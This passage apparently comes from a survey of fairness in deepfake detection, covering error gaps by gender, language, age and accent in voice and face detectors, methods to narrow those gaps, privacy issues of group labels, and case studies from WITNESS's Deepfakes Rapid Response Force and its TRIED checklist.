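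Results from other tests also differ on which gender has more errors. *FairSSD* (2024), an audit of six older detectors on genuine speech, found more false alarms for men. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, the corpus associated with higher error for women in El Kheir and colleagues' results. Women had the lower error rate with both detectors, at 6.8% against 7.4% for men with one and 11.7% against 15.4% with the other. The test recordings were different, which seems to be enough to reverse the gap. Face detectors fairly consistently produce more false alarms for women than for men, but voice detectors show no such pattern.

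### Does a widely spoken language protect its speakers?

English and Chinese dominate the labelled corpora, so their speakers might be the best protected. *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training detectors on only those two languages and testing them on 46. The fakes used in training and testing came from the same six speech generators, so unfamiliar generators could not explain a difference between languages.

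Without a pretrained front end, AASIST works directly on sound. Its error rate was 0.6% in English, 3.5% in Chinese, 9.7% in French and 20.3% in Hindi, even though French and Hindi are among the world's most widely spoken languages. For 37 other languages pooled together, the rate was only 4.9%. Adding a front end pretrained on many languages brought all these rates below 1%. The front end had not been trained on labelled fakes in Hindi, but its pretraining covered 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, according to Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*. Ordinary recordings of a language can apparently make up for much of the shortage of labelled ones, though it helped here that the detector had already been trained on the tools used to make the fakes.

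In *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues built a test from recordings in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, all spoken in South-East Asia. When they trained the detector AASIST on codec fakes in English and Chinese, its error rate was 6.8% on those languages and 28.1% on the new test. Training it on both sets of languages lowered the error on the new test to 15.7% but raised it on English and Chinese to 8.2%. Their own larger system, trained on the same combined data, had error rates of 2.8% and 1.7%, so a better model can serve both groups well.

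The paper attributes the original failure to features of the languages, including tone. Tone can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese is tonal and Hindi, Indonesian and Malay are not. The genuine recordings also came from different sources, such as YouTube and volunteer collections, and that difference alone could confuse a detector. The results show that local training data helps, but not which property of the data is responsible.

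El Kheir and colleagues compared 23 languages in their *DeepFense* tests. Among detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, only those with the Wav2Vec2 front end had difficulty with Swahili, with error rates of 14.5% to 15.8%, compared with about 2% for EAT and WavLM. Detectors trained on CodecFake all had difficulty with German, with error rates of 29% to 36%, while Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were consistently easy. Irish had an error rate of about 6% with two front ends and 43% with EAT. They suspect that fake voices in the easy languages have more obvious flaws. If so, fakes can be harder to detect in a language with many speakers, because companies have more reason to build convincing speech generators for it.

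Training a detector on its users' language doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Detectors trained on ADD 2023, a Chinese corpus, had an average error of 50.6% on Chinese tests, compared with 28.4% for those trained on CodecFake. Detectors trained on a Spanish corpus had the second-lowest average error across all 13 test sets, most of which are in English or Chinese. The kinds of fake in a corpus seem to matter at least as much as its language.

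All of these tests used fakes that researchers had made. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead collected clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages, and tested 11 detectors on them. Nine of the detectors had an error rate below 8% on ASVspoof 2019, but all 11 had error rates between 40% and 50% on the social media clips. *ML-ITW* reports results by language for three detectors: AASIST, a detector with a pretrained front end (ML_SSLFG), and an audio language model (ALLM4ADD). The table gives their equal error rates for a selection of languages.

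| Language | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Chinese | 52.0% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| French | 16.4% | 80.4% | 43.0% |
| German | 40.7% | 52.5% | 39.3% |
| Hindi | 37.4% | 42.8% | 46.9% |
| Hebrew | 45.3% | 1.4% | 43.8% |
| Hungarian | 4.7% | 33.4% | 35.3% |

English and Chinese speakers get no clear advantage from any of the three detectors. But the extreme values are unreliable, because English and Chinese take up more than 19 of the 28.4 hours of audio, while eight of the other languages, including French, Hebrew and Hungarian, share at most about five. The 80.4% for French, which means the detector generally scored genuine speech as more suspicious than fakes, could come from a few clips of a few politicians.

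Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) compared languages more evenly in *BabelFake*. They recorded about 100 consenting participants in each of five languages (English, German, Italian, French and Spanish), using the same tasks and the same set of deepfake tools for each. No language was consistently harder for the detectors. SpeechForensics, which looks for mismatches between voice and lip movements, had its highest AUC in Spanish (83.8%) and its lowest in Italian (77.5%), with English at 81.0%. Another detector did best in English when trained on the English dataset DeepSpeak, and best in Italian when trained on a multilingual one.

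Most of these detectors use video as well as audio. The two that use only audio had AUCs of 60% and 44%, so the study is weak evidence about voice-only detection. It also covers only widely spoken European languages, which leaves out the speakers with the most reason to worry.

Speakers are better protected when a detector has been trained on recordings of their language, labelled or unlabelled, and English usually has that advantage. But the benefit is easily lost when the fakes come from an unfamiliar tool or a clip has passed through a social media platform, so these studies do not show that a widely spoken language guarantees better protection. For smaller languages, the main danger is a detector without multilingual pretraining or local examples, as the South-East Asian test shows. A vendor's average over "50 languages" would be little guide to how well its detector works in any one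 of them.

### Age, accent and impaired speech

Staněk and colleagues built SCDF to study the effect of a speaker's characteristics. They took genuine speech from European Parliament recordings of 25 women and 25 men, looked up the speakers' birth dates, and cloned their voices with four tools to make 236,000 fakes. For four of the five detectors that they tested, the error rate was highest for speakers aged 70 or over:

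| Training corpus and back end | Aged 20–39 | Aged 50–59 | Aged 70+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, AASIST | 6.0% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019, MHFA | 12.6% | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| ASVspoof 5, AASIST | 16.3% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| ASVspoof 5, MHFA | 9.2% | 12.4% | 16.7% |
| ASVspoof 5, SLS | 12.3% | 15.9% | 20.3% |

Staněk and colleagues conclude that detectors are more likely to miss fakes of older speakers. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat each clip as independent evidence. With 50 speakers in five age groups, each group has only about ten people, so a couple of unusual voices could account for much of the trend. All the speakers are also experienced at speaking in public. In the same dataset, German is the hardest language for three of the five detectors and the second hardest for the other two. This fits El Kheir and colleagues' results with CodecFake,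 but the dataset has only ten German speakers.

*FairSSD* measured the opposite error, genuine speech flagged as fake, using real recordings from a collection of 1.7 million, sorted into 28 demographic sets. Teenagers and people in their sixties had more false alarms than other age groups, and English speakers with South Asian and Australian accents had more than those with other accents. If both this and the SCDF result hold for current detectors, older people are more likely to have a fake of their voice missed and more likely to have their own voice flagged. But *FairSSD* dates from April 2024 and tested even older detectors, so its figures are better treated as evidence of a possible problem than as a description of today's products.

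The main speech datasets would not reveal a gap in accuracy between accents even if it were large. Only two of the datasets that Zhu and colleagues reviewed explicitly cover different accents. They report that one popular detector was right 96% of the time on "accented English", but the dataset, HABLA, contains Latin American Spanish, so the result does not show how the detector would treat an Indian or Nigerian speaker of English.

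*FairSSD* also found that the detectors were unfair to people with speech impairments. This may be because most genuine training recordings are of fluent speakers reading prepared text, so a detector may mistake irregular pauses, slurring or an unusual pitch for signs of synthetic speech. Better training data can't help people who have lost their voice and speak through a synthetic copy of it, because even a perfect detector would flag their speech as synthetic.

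### Genuine speech that software has cleaned

Software can also make a detector classify a fluent speaker's real voice as synthetic. Zhu and colleagues tested a widely used detector, which combines the multilingual pretrained front end with AASIST and was trained on ASVspoof 2019, on recordings of real people after speech-enhancement systems had removed noise and echo. At a threshold of 0.5, it labeled 82% of this genuine speech fake. It did even worse on genuine speech rebuilt with a vocoder, a program that turns a spectrogram back into sound, with an accuracy of only 2% on one such dataset. Its accuracy was 8.7% on genuine speech that had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

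The enhancement systems were mostly powerful research models that partly regenerate the voice, and the test used one detector at one threshold, so the noise filter in an ordinary phone may cause far fewer errors. But video-call software often removes noise in real time. The people at risk include a patient who phones a bank from a noisy ward, a witness whose footage an editor cleans up before checking it, and a doctor like Perumal who cleans up the sound of her educational videos. Someone with a quiet room and a good microphone needs such software less. Poor sound is also a disadvantage in itself with some detectors. El Kheir and colleagues found that error rates varied considerably with recording quality for detectors with Wav2Vec2 and WavLM front ends.

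Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about what counts as fake. Chetia Phukan and colleagues made their South-East Asian fakes by passing genuine recordings through neural codecs, which left the speaker and the words unchanged. Zhu and colleagues would label the processed recordings as genuine. They argue that training a detector to treat such speech as fake teaches it to flag the traces of harmless processing. CodecFake also contains this kind of material, so a developer who chooses it for its lower error rates and smaller gender gap may get more false alarms for people whose recordings software has cleaned.

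## Ways to narrow the gaps in general detectors

A developer can narrow a gap between groups by choosing a different corpus, such as CodecFake instead of ASVspoof 2019, by changing the training loss, or by changing how the network's scores become decisions without altering the network. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on faces.

### Changing the training data

The simplest way to balance a training set is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest, but this can discard almost all the images. Ezeakunne and colleagues divide the AI-Face training images into six groups by gender and skin tone. The largest has about 485,000 images and the smallest about 4,600, so balancing them this way would leave about 27,600 of the roughly 1.3 million images.

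*Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (Ju, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on FaceForensics++, with eight groups defined by gender and race. Xception's AUC fell from 92.8% to 83.2% and its false alarm rate rose from 22.1% to 50.8%. The gap in false alarm rates between groups widened from 17.9 to 28.9 percentage points. The balanced set was probably too small to train a good detector, and a poor detector can also be less fair.

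A developer can instead keep every image and draw from the small groups more often. Ezeakunne and colleagues do this, drawing 300,000 images in each of 15 passes, with all six groups equally likely. The network trains on each image in the smallest group about 160 times and each image in the largest only once or twice. This repetition adds no new faces to the small group. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 images, the method narrowed the widest gap from 17.2 to 14.3 points but raised the false alarm rate from 12.2% to 12.7%.

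Balancing training data can also do harm when imbalance was not the problem. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (May 2026), Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila reweighted the nearly balanced training data of ASVspoof 5 as a check. The error rate of the detector AASIST rose from 24.9% to 27.8% for women and from 21.4% to 23.9% for men, and the gap in false alarm rates widened from 7.8 to 12.7 points.

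Image generators can produce faces of any age or ancestry, but Brown and Russell, who review their use to make up for the shortage, are sceptical. Networks trained only on synthetic faces are less accurate on real ones, and a detector can learn the flaws of one particular generator, so any gain in fairness may disappear on real footage. In deepfake detection, a generated face is also itself a fake, so it can add to a group's fakes but not to its genuine examples. A network trained on many fakes and few genuine pictures of a group could learn to treat that group's faces as suspicious.

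In *Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos*, Yoshii, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2025) mix existing pictures of people instead of generating new ones. Their software splits a picture into broad patterns of colour and shading, which include skin tone, and fine detail, where traces of forgery tend to lie. It keeps the fine detail and replaces a square patch of the broad patterns with the same patch from another picture, so the network trains on the same forgery traces with different colouring. The software also sorts the images into clusters and draws more often from small ones, so no one has to label the people. Yoshii and colleagues report a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on four face datasets than the methods they compared it with.

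Balancing the training data does seem to help when there is enough of it. *FairForensics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a face benchmark balanced by sex, age and race, and reports that detectors trained on balanced data tend to have smaller gaps and do better on unfamiliar datasets. This is compatible with the result from Ju and colleagues, who balanced an old collection by cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

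### Changing what training minimises

Instead of the average penalty over all images, Ju and colleagues minimise the average over the worst-served fraction of them. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that also has a use in finance. For *n* images with penalties ℓ₁ to ℓₙ and a chosen fraction α:

CVaR = minimum over λ of [ λ + (1 ÷ α*n*) × sum over *i* of max(0, ℓᵢ − λ) ]

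Only images with a penalty above the cut-off λ add to the sum. At the best λ, the whole expression equals the average of the α*n* largest penalties.

Suppose ten images have penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4, and α is 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.4. The two largest penalties average 1.2, and the formula gives the same number at λ = 0.4:

0.4 + (1 ÷ 2) × (0.6 + 1.0) = 1.2

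Suppose a change to the network could either lower each of the eight small penalties by 0.05 or lower each of the two large ones by 0.15. Helping the eight easy images lowers the average to 0.36 but leaves the CVaR at 1.2. Helping the two hard ones lowers the average only to 0.37 but lowers the CVaR to 1.05. Ordinary training therefore leads to the change that helps the easy images, and training on CVaR to the one that helps the hard images.

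The method needs no group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average penalty cannot exceed the CVaR, because at worst its members are the images with the largest penalties. Lowering the CVaR therefore limits how badly the detector can do on any such group. Smaller groups have no such guarantee. Ju and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so the guarantee does not cover groups with less than a tenth of the images, and African and Indian people each made up far less than a tenth of FaceForensics++. The images with the largest penalties may also just be blurred or mislabelled.

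A second version uses group labels. It computes a penalty for each group from that group's hardest images, gives all groups equal weight, and minimises the average penalty of the worst-served groups. The table shows the results for Xception on FaceForensics++.

| Training method | AUC | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Gap in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 94.4% | 22.1% | 17.9 points |
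| CVaR over images, no labels | 97.1% | 94.3% | 9.5% | 9.7 points |
| CVaR over labelled groups | 97.5% | 95.4% | 11.5% | 6.6 points |

These figures come from single training runs. Over five runs, the gap averaged 24.0 points with ordinary training, 13.8 for the version without labels and 11.5 for the version with them. Results for the version without labels varied so much between runs (standard deviation 11.9 points) that its smaller gap could be due to chance. The evidence for the version with labels is stronger.

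On Celeb-DF, the version with labels narrowed the false alarm gap from 11.8 to 3.8 points, but the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 84.5%, so the share of missed fakes rose almost fourfold. Much of the improvement came from the detector flagging fewer videos of every kind. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened because they chose the settings by looking at false alarms alone.

Brown and Russell later tested the version without labels on their 14 groups. On the familiar fakes of OpenForensics, it raised Xception's worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 95.2% without lowering accuracy for any group. But on Face2Face, the forgery method left out of training, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.1% to 24.6%. Better average performance on the hard training images does not help much with a forgery method missing from those images.

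Newer training methods mostly try to stop the network from using group-related features. In *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025) remove the parts of a network whose responses differ most between groups, then train the rest so that each group's scores follow the overall distribution. They report the highest AUC of the methods they compared, 97.7%, but which method is fairest depends on the measure. When the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate are summed across combinations of race and gender, their method scores 20.2 points, against 14.4 for Ju and colleagues' version with labels.

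### Intersectional invariant learning

The most impressive numbers come from Ezeakunne and colleagues, who in October 2026 published a method that they call intersectional invariant learning. Before each update of the network, software sorts the six groups of gender and skin tone into bundles, and looks for the sorting that makes the bundles' average penalties differ most. It then updates the network to lower this quantity:

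sum over *k* of *L*ₖ + weight × sum over *k* of (slope of *L*ₖ at *w* = 1)²

Here *L*ₖ is the average penalty in bundle *k*, and *w* is a number that multiplies the detector's output. If the slope for a bundle is not zero, the detector would do better on the people in that bundle by being a little more or less confident. A large slope therefore means that the same score has a different meaning for that bundle. Training also includes balanced sampling and penalties on differences between groups in false alarm rates and in the share of images flagged.

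On AI-Face, the widest gap across the six groups was 1.5 points, compared with 9.6 points for the best competing method. The false alarm rate was 2.4% overall and at most 3.4% for any group, and the detection rate was above 97% for every group. If these results hold up, every group benefited.

There are reasons to wait before relying on it. Ezeakunne and colleagues tested only one network, Xception. They scored the detector separately on four of the collections inside AI-Face, but they acknowledge that this does not test it on new data, since the training images came from the same collections. Even so, the widest gap on the FaceForensics++ part was 24.1 points. They used a fairness score to choose among versions of the trained network, and the winning score, 6.09, is exactly what their published test results add up to. They therefore seem to have chosen the winner on the test set, which would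 make the result look better than it should, though probably only slightly because the runner-up scored 6.35. The disagreement with Lin and colleagues over skin tone also remains unresolved.

### Correcting a finished detector

Operators who buy a detector usually cannot retrain it, but they can set a separate threshold for each group, as in the earlier example of a group whose videos all scored 0.1 higher.

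In the May study, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila gave men and women separate thresholds, each set at the group's own equal error rate on held-out recordings. The gap in false alarm rates fell from 7.8 to 3.6 points for AASIST and from 5.4 to 1.4 for a detector with the Wav2Vec2 front end. They report no loss of accuracy, but they measure accuracy by the equal error rate. That rate does not depend on where the threshold is set, so it could not have shown a loss.

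The July study by Fursule and colleagues is less encouraging. Across nine training mixes, the same kind of threshold narrowed the average false alarm gap only from 1.52 to 1.37 points. Thresholds that equalised detection rates widened the false alarm gap to 2.6 points. When the researchers set thresholds on one type of fake and applied them to others, false alarm rates rose above 70%. Both studies used only ASVspoof 5 and only the labels "male" and "female", so they don't show how these thresholds would work for different accents, ages or languages.

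Brown and Russell tried a separate threshold for each of 14 groups of faces. They searched values in steps of 0.01 and chose the set that gave the highest accuracy for the worst-performing group on validation data, which are labelled images set aside for this purpose. They also devised two methods that need no group labels, one of which sorts faces into 6, 8 or 10 clusters and sets a threshold for each.

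The other, which they call Face-Feature Tuning, corrects the score itself. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns each face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for similar faces. A small network then takes the embedding and the detector's score and outputs a corrected score. It learns from validation images labelled real or fake, and the original detector doesn't change. For faces in one region of the embedding space, the correction is roughly

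corrected log-odds = *a* × (original log-odds) + *b*

where the log-odds of a score *p* are log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* differ between regions. Take a genuine face with a score of 0.62, which an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would flag. Its log-odds are about 0.49. If the detector tends to score genuine faces like this one too high, the small network might learn *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.8. The corrected log-odds are −0.31, which is a score of 0.42, and the false alarm disappears. An *a* below 1 would instead make the detector less confident in both directions.

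The table shows Xception's results on the familiar fakes in OpenForensics. A group counts as no worse off if its accuracy did not fall.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in detection rate | Gap in false alarm rate | Groups no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 94.9% | 92.9% | 15.4 points | 5.3 points | |
| Threshold per labelled group | 92.7% | 87.0% | 42.1 points | 18.7 points | 2 of 14 |
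| Threshold per cluster | 94.1% | 92.6% | 13.0 points | 6.3 points | 0 of 14 |
| Face-embedding correction | 95.6% | 94.1% | 14.0 points | 6.3 points | 13 of 14 |

Brown and Russell chose the separate thresholds to raise accuracy for the worst-served group, but on the test data that accuracy fell by almost six points. It cannot have fallen on the validation data, because the original threshold was one of the options, so the choice did not carry over to new images. Small groups are a likely cause, since a threshold that fits a few dozen validation faces may fit a few dozen new ones badly. The goal may also have contributed. Worst-group accuracy doesn't change when a better-served group loses accuracy but stays above the minimum, so optimizing for it did little to protect the other 13 groups.

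The face-embedding correction did better for nearly everyone, but it widened the false alarm gap by a point. It is less accurate than retraining with Ju and colleagues' CVaR loss, which reached 95.2% for the worst-served group on the same test. It is mainly useful to operators who cannot retrain.

On Face2Face, the correction raised Xception's accuracy from 41.4% to 63.9% and its worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 42.0%. But the gap between groups grew from 23.7 to 55.2 points in detection rates and from 34.6 to 41.2 points in false alarm rates. The AUC rose only from 58.1% to 59.8%, so the corrected detector was barely better at ranking fakes above genuine videos, and most of the extra accuracy must have come from flagging a different share of the videos. Brown and Russell also note that the correction needs a representative validation set and may fail when something covers a face or the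 picture quality is poor.

### Levelling down

Levelling down can also make every group worse off. Suppose the operator in the earlier example of groups A and B replaces half of the detector's decisions, chosen at random, with coin flips. The detection rate falls from 95% to 72.5% for group A and from 80% to 65% for group B, while the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 27.5% for group A and from 10% to 30% for group B. This halves both gaps, and using coin flips for every decision would eliminate them. The gaps also disappear when a detector's scores carry no information about what is fake.

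Training can also produce this result unintentionally. The same trick, used deliberately, won the NeurIPS fairness prize. When Ezeakunne and colleagues added only balanced sampling and the penalty on the false alarm gap, without the invariance term, their detector flagged every image. Its AUC was still 94%, so it ranked fakes above genuine images fairly well, but it scored every image above the 0.5 threshold.

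In milder cases, the gap narrows while error rates rise for both groups, which is easy to mistake for progress. In the May voice study, a method that penalises differences in error between men and women over a whole pass through the data narrowed AASIST's gap in equal error rate from 3.6 to 2.5 points. The error rate rose from 24.9% to 25.8% for women and from 21.4% to 23.2% for men. Another method trains the detector so that a second network cannot tell a speaker's gender from the detector's internal features. For the Wav2Vec2 detector, this cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.4 points by raising both error rates to about 34%. With AASIST, the same method lowered both error rates by about two points, but the gap in false alarms stayed at 7.8 points.

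To catch such cases, Brown and Russell report overall accuracy and the number of groups that are no worse off alongside the gaps. These checks help, but one detector in their own results did well on them even though it could not tell fakes from genuine videos. MobileNetV3-Small, retrained with the CVaR loss and tested on Face2Face, had the narrowest gaps of any detector in that test, the highest accuracy (67.4%) and the highest worst-group accuracy (50%). Twelve of the 14 groups were no worse off than with the original detector, which was itself close to guessing. Yet the retrained detector's AUC was 50.8%, about the same as chance. The most likely explanation is that about two thirds of the test videos belonged to one class and the detector assigned nearly all the videos to that class. Any accuracy figure from this test, including the 63.9% for the face-embedding correction, may partly reflect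 the same effect.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to treating equal rates as the goal. Researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, they argue, and many methods narrow the gap by making some or all groups worse off. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because researchers adopt it through their choice of measure, without noticing or arguing for it. They see no reason to want a change that hurts people in one group and helps nobody in the worse-served group. They would rather require a minimum level of performance for every group and improve performance for groups that fall below it.

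A defender of equal rates can reply that fairness also depends on how an institution treats people, not only on how well each person ends up. If a bank's voice check wrongly rejects women twice as often as men, women have a complaint against the bank that men do not. The complaint stands even if every available remedy would reject more men without accepting more women. On this view, the bank owes its customers equal treatment, much as a court owes it to defendants.

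This reply is stronger for false alarms than for missed fakes. Part of the harm of a false alarm is comparative. If a platform keeps marking one group's recordings as fake, audiences may start to distrust that group, and spreading the same errors evenly would avoid this. A missed fake does most of its harm whether or not other people are affected by similar errors. A patient who pays for a fake eye cure loses the same money whether or not the detector also misses fakes of other doctors. The reply also can't justify a detector that flags everything, since an institution that rejects every genuine recording wrongs all of its customers.

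On familiar fakes, operators rarely have to weaken protection to make it more equal, because both CVaR training and the face-embedding correction helped nearly every group. The tradeoff is harder to avoid on unfamiliar fakes. Every method that Brown and Russell tried on Face2Face left at least one of the 14 groups worse off than before.

### Group labels and privacy

Separate thresholds require the operator to know each person's group at the time of the check. A bank may have its customers' gender on record, but a platform screening an advertisement has no such record for the person on screen and cannot ask the uploader, who may be a scammer. The platform would have to guess with a classifier such as FairFace, and a wrong guess would mean the wrong threshold. Face swaps are harder still because the face and body may belong to people from different groups. A scammer could also alter a fake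 until the classifier assigned it to the group with the most lenient threshold.

Training methods need group labels only once. These methods include the version of CVaR over labelled groups, intersectional invariant learning and *FairReL* (August 2026), which also tries to remove group-related features from the network. But someone still has to label hundreds of thousands of faces by race, gender or age, often without the consent of the people shown. Yoshii and colleagues point out that such labels are expensive and often unavailable. Leaked or misused labels could also help someone sort people by ancestry. Brown and Russell note that collecting the labels can be legally or ethically problematic, and present their own method as a way to avoid this.

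This correction creates a privacy risk of its own. It uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network whose embeddings can identify people as well as adjust scores. An operator would compute an embedding for every face it checks, including those of people who would never enrol in likeness matching. The operator could delete each embedding after use, but the people in the videos would have to trust it to do so.

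A correction method that doesn't use labels still needs them for evaluation. Brown and Russell used labels predicted by FairFace to check whether their label-free correction was fair. An operator without any labels could not tell whether a change had helped or hurt the worst-served group.

Developers could keep group labels out of the detector and collect them only for a test set, from volunteers who state their own group and agree to this use, as in Casual Conversations v2. A few thousand volunteers would then give up some privacy, instead of everyone whose face appears in an upload. The volunteers would also have to agree to fakes of themselves, since a test without fakes can measure only false alarms. A test with 1,000 fakes per group, to keep chance differences small, would need 14,000 fakes for 14 groups, and new ones whenever forgery tools changed.

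## Detection tools in the hands of journalists and fact-checkers

Benchmarks measure a detector's errors over thousands of clips, but a fact-checker usually has one clip, often a copy of a copy, and little time to decide whether it is genuine. Some of the best evidence of how detectors perform in that situation comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. WITNESS, a non-profit that works on video and human rights, launched it in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send the Force suspicious recordings, and about forty media-forensics experts analyse them for free.

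### A minister's two recordings

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the Tamil Nadu state leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it, a voice resembling that of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Annamalai then released a much clearer 56-second clip in which the voice praised the BJP. Thiagarajan said both were fabricated. Three teams from the Force tested the clips, according to Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023).

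| Team | Method | Noisy clip | Clear clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Human listeners, then its own detector | Inconclusive | Authentic (detector 87% confident) |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Matched him at the start, then less well, perhaps because of noise | Matched him throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Its own audio models and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

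The teams agreed on the clear clip and gave three different answers on the noisy one. Thiagarajan had no conclusive way to prove the noisy clip was fake if it was, but its poor sound helped him deny it if it was genuine. The Quint later described him as a former finance minister, but Rest of World's report does not link the recordings to his leaving the post.

DeepMedia judged the clear clip genuine partly because no speech generator of the time could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent so well. This argument relied on generators' poor coverage of the accent, so it weakens as they improve, and an analyst could not safely reuse it today.

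### Recordings unlike the training data

In a leaked walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. The detectors failed because their training data had no walkie-talkie audio, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), and the analysts reported low confidence instead of guessing. The Force's experts also struggled with a recorded conversation from Sudan because their tool could not process the local language, according to *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025). After receiving cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some teams updated their models to handle noisy audio, which may help with later recordings.

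*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a 2025 case from Bolivia involving a leaked WhatsApp conversation in which the former president Evo Morales allegedly planned to disrupt the elections. The Force received only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. Re-recording can lead a detector to flag genuine speech, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but it can also hide a fake. In a February 2024 test for the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, a detector rated a downloaded copy of a fake phone message from President Biden 74% likely to be fake, but rated a re-recorded copy "highly likely real".

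The experts also noted that the detectors' training data did not include Bolivian Spanish. In what was probably the same case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic.

For most languages, no such linguist is available. In a Cambodian case in which a former prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination, some tools could not analyse the audio because they did not support Khmer. In 2025 the experts again named Khmer as a gap in the training data, along with Libyan Arabic dialects. They said several times that they did not know the local language or context well enough to spot a tool's mistakes, so they had to rely on its output. People who speak a poorly covered language can therefore lack both a reliable detector and someone who could correct its errors. Wojciak and anlen,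 however, see audio detection moving towards models that work equally well across languages, which fits the benchmark gains from multilingual pretraining.

Video detectors have a similar problem, because many analyse only faces and are ineffective on footage of explosions, fires or night-time fighting. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran. Someone had made the clip by filming security-camera footage on a monitor.

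### A genuine speech dismissed as fake

Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) describe a video from Ghana's 2024 election campaign that showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. The promise caused an uproar because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. Prempeh's campaign team quickly said the video was doctored.

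The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter beside him on stage had signed, and they gave different answers. Journalists then compared videos of the speech from different angles, and his words were the same in all of them. The campaign still claimed the video had been manipulated. Ghanaian newsrooms had neither the tools nor the expertise for a forensic analysis, so they turned to the Force.

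Four teams reviewed the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two ran detectors, which found no signs of tampering, but the teams relied mainly on the content, including the crowd, the interpreter and the different camera angles. They argued that AI could not yet generate a full-body fake from several angles with lips, sound and hands in perfect synchrony. That argument is weaker now, because by the end of 2025 Wojciak and anlen were describing video models that produce longer scenes with synchronised movement and speech. Footage from several independent cameras is still good evidence.

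The consequence for Prempeh was mild. His denial failed, and his camp went silent after the findings, but newsrooms had to prove that he had said what several cameras recorded. A third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024 involved politicians falsely claiming that genuine content was AI-generated.

Detectors can also wrongly flag genuine footage as AI-generated. In Georgia, the Force's analysis flagged a genuine video used as evidence in a legal case against protesters, because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. The experts recognised these as ordinary edits, but a court that had only the score might have discarded the video. Online detectors also wrongly flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

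### Why the caseload gives no failure rate

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* summarises the Force's first two years. Audio made up 64% of cases, video 31% and images 5%. Partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases, Asia and Europe 28% each, and Latin America 14%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detectors failed to give reliable results because of problems such as heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts.

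The 36% figure is not a failure rate for detectors in general. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join or use the Force, describes the Force as analysing "some of the most difficult" cases, and newsrooms have little reason to send in fakes they can expose themselves. The figure can also leave out failures, because some experts declined to analyse very poor-quality clips, and people who have never heard of the Force send it nothing.

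The figure also does not show that detectors fail more often in Africa than in Europe, because WITNESS does not break it down by region. For many cases there is no independent proof of what was genuine, only the experts' agreement.

Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes why. The Sudanese recording shows that a detector can be useless on radio traffic. Causes are harder to establish when several problems occur together. When detection results for a Ghanaian video of a politician were unreliable, experts blamed the combination of darker skin and heavy compression. One video can't separate the effects of the two, and the benchmark results on skin tone contradict each other.

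### What TRIED requires beyond accuracy

WITNESS used these cases, along with interviews with fact-checkers and the Force's experts, to write the Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection benchmark, or TRIED. It is a checklist for developers rather than a set of test clips, and it covers six areas:

- **Real-world conditions:** the tool works on compressed, noisy and re-shared files.
- **Transparency:** it explains its results and limits in plain language, avoids labels such as "real" and "fake", and points to the suspicious moment or region.
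- **Accessibility:** its intended users can afford it and operate it without advanced technical skills, ideally offline.
- **Fairness:** its training data and testers represent different groups, languages and regions.
- **Durability:** its developers update it regularly and withdraw it if they stop.
- **Fit with other checks:** it supports other ways of verifying a clip instead of replacing them.

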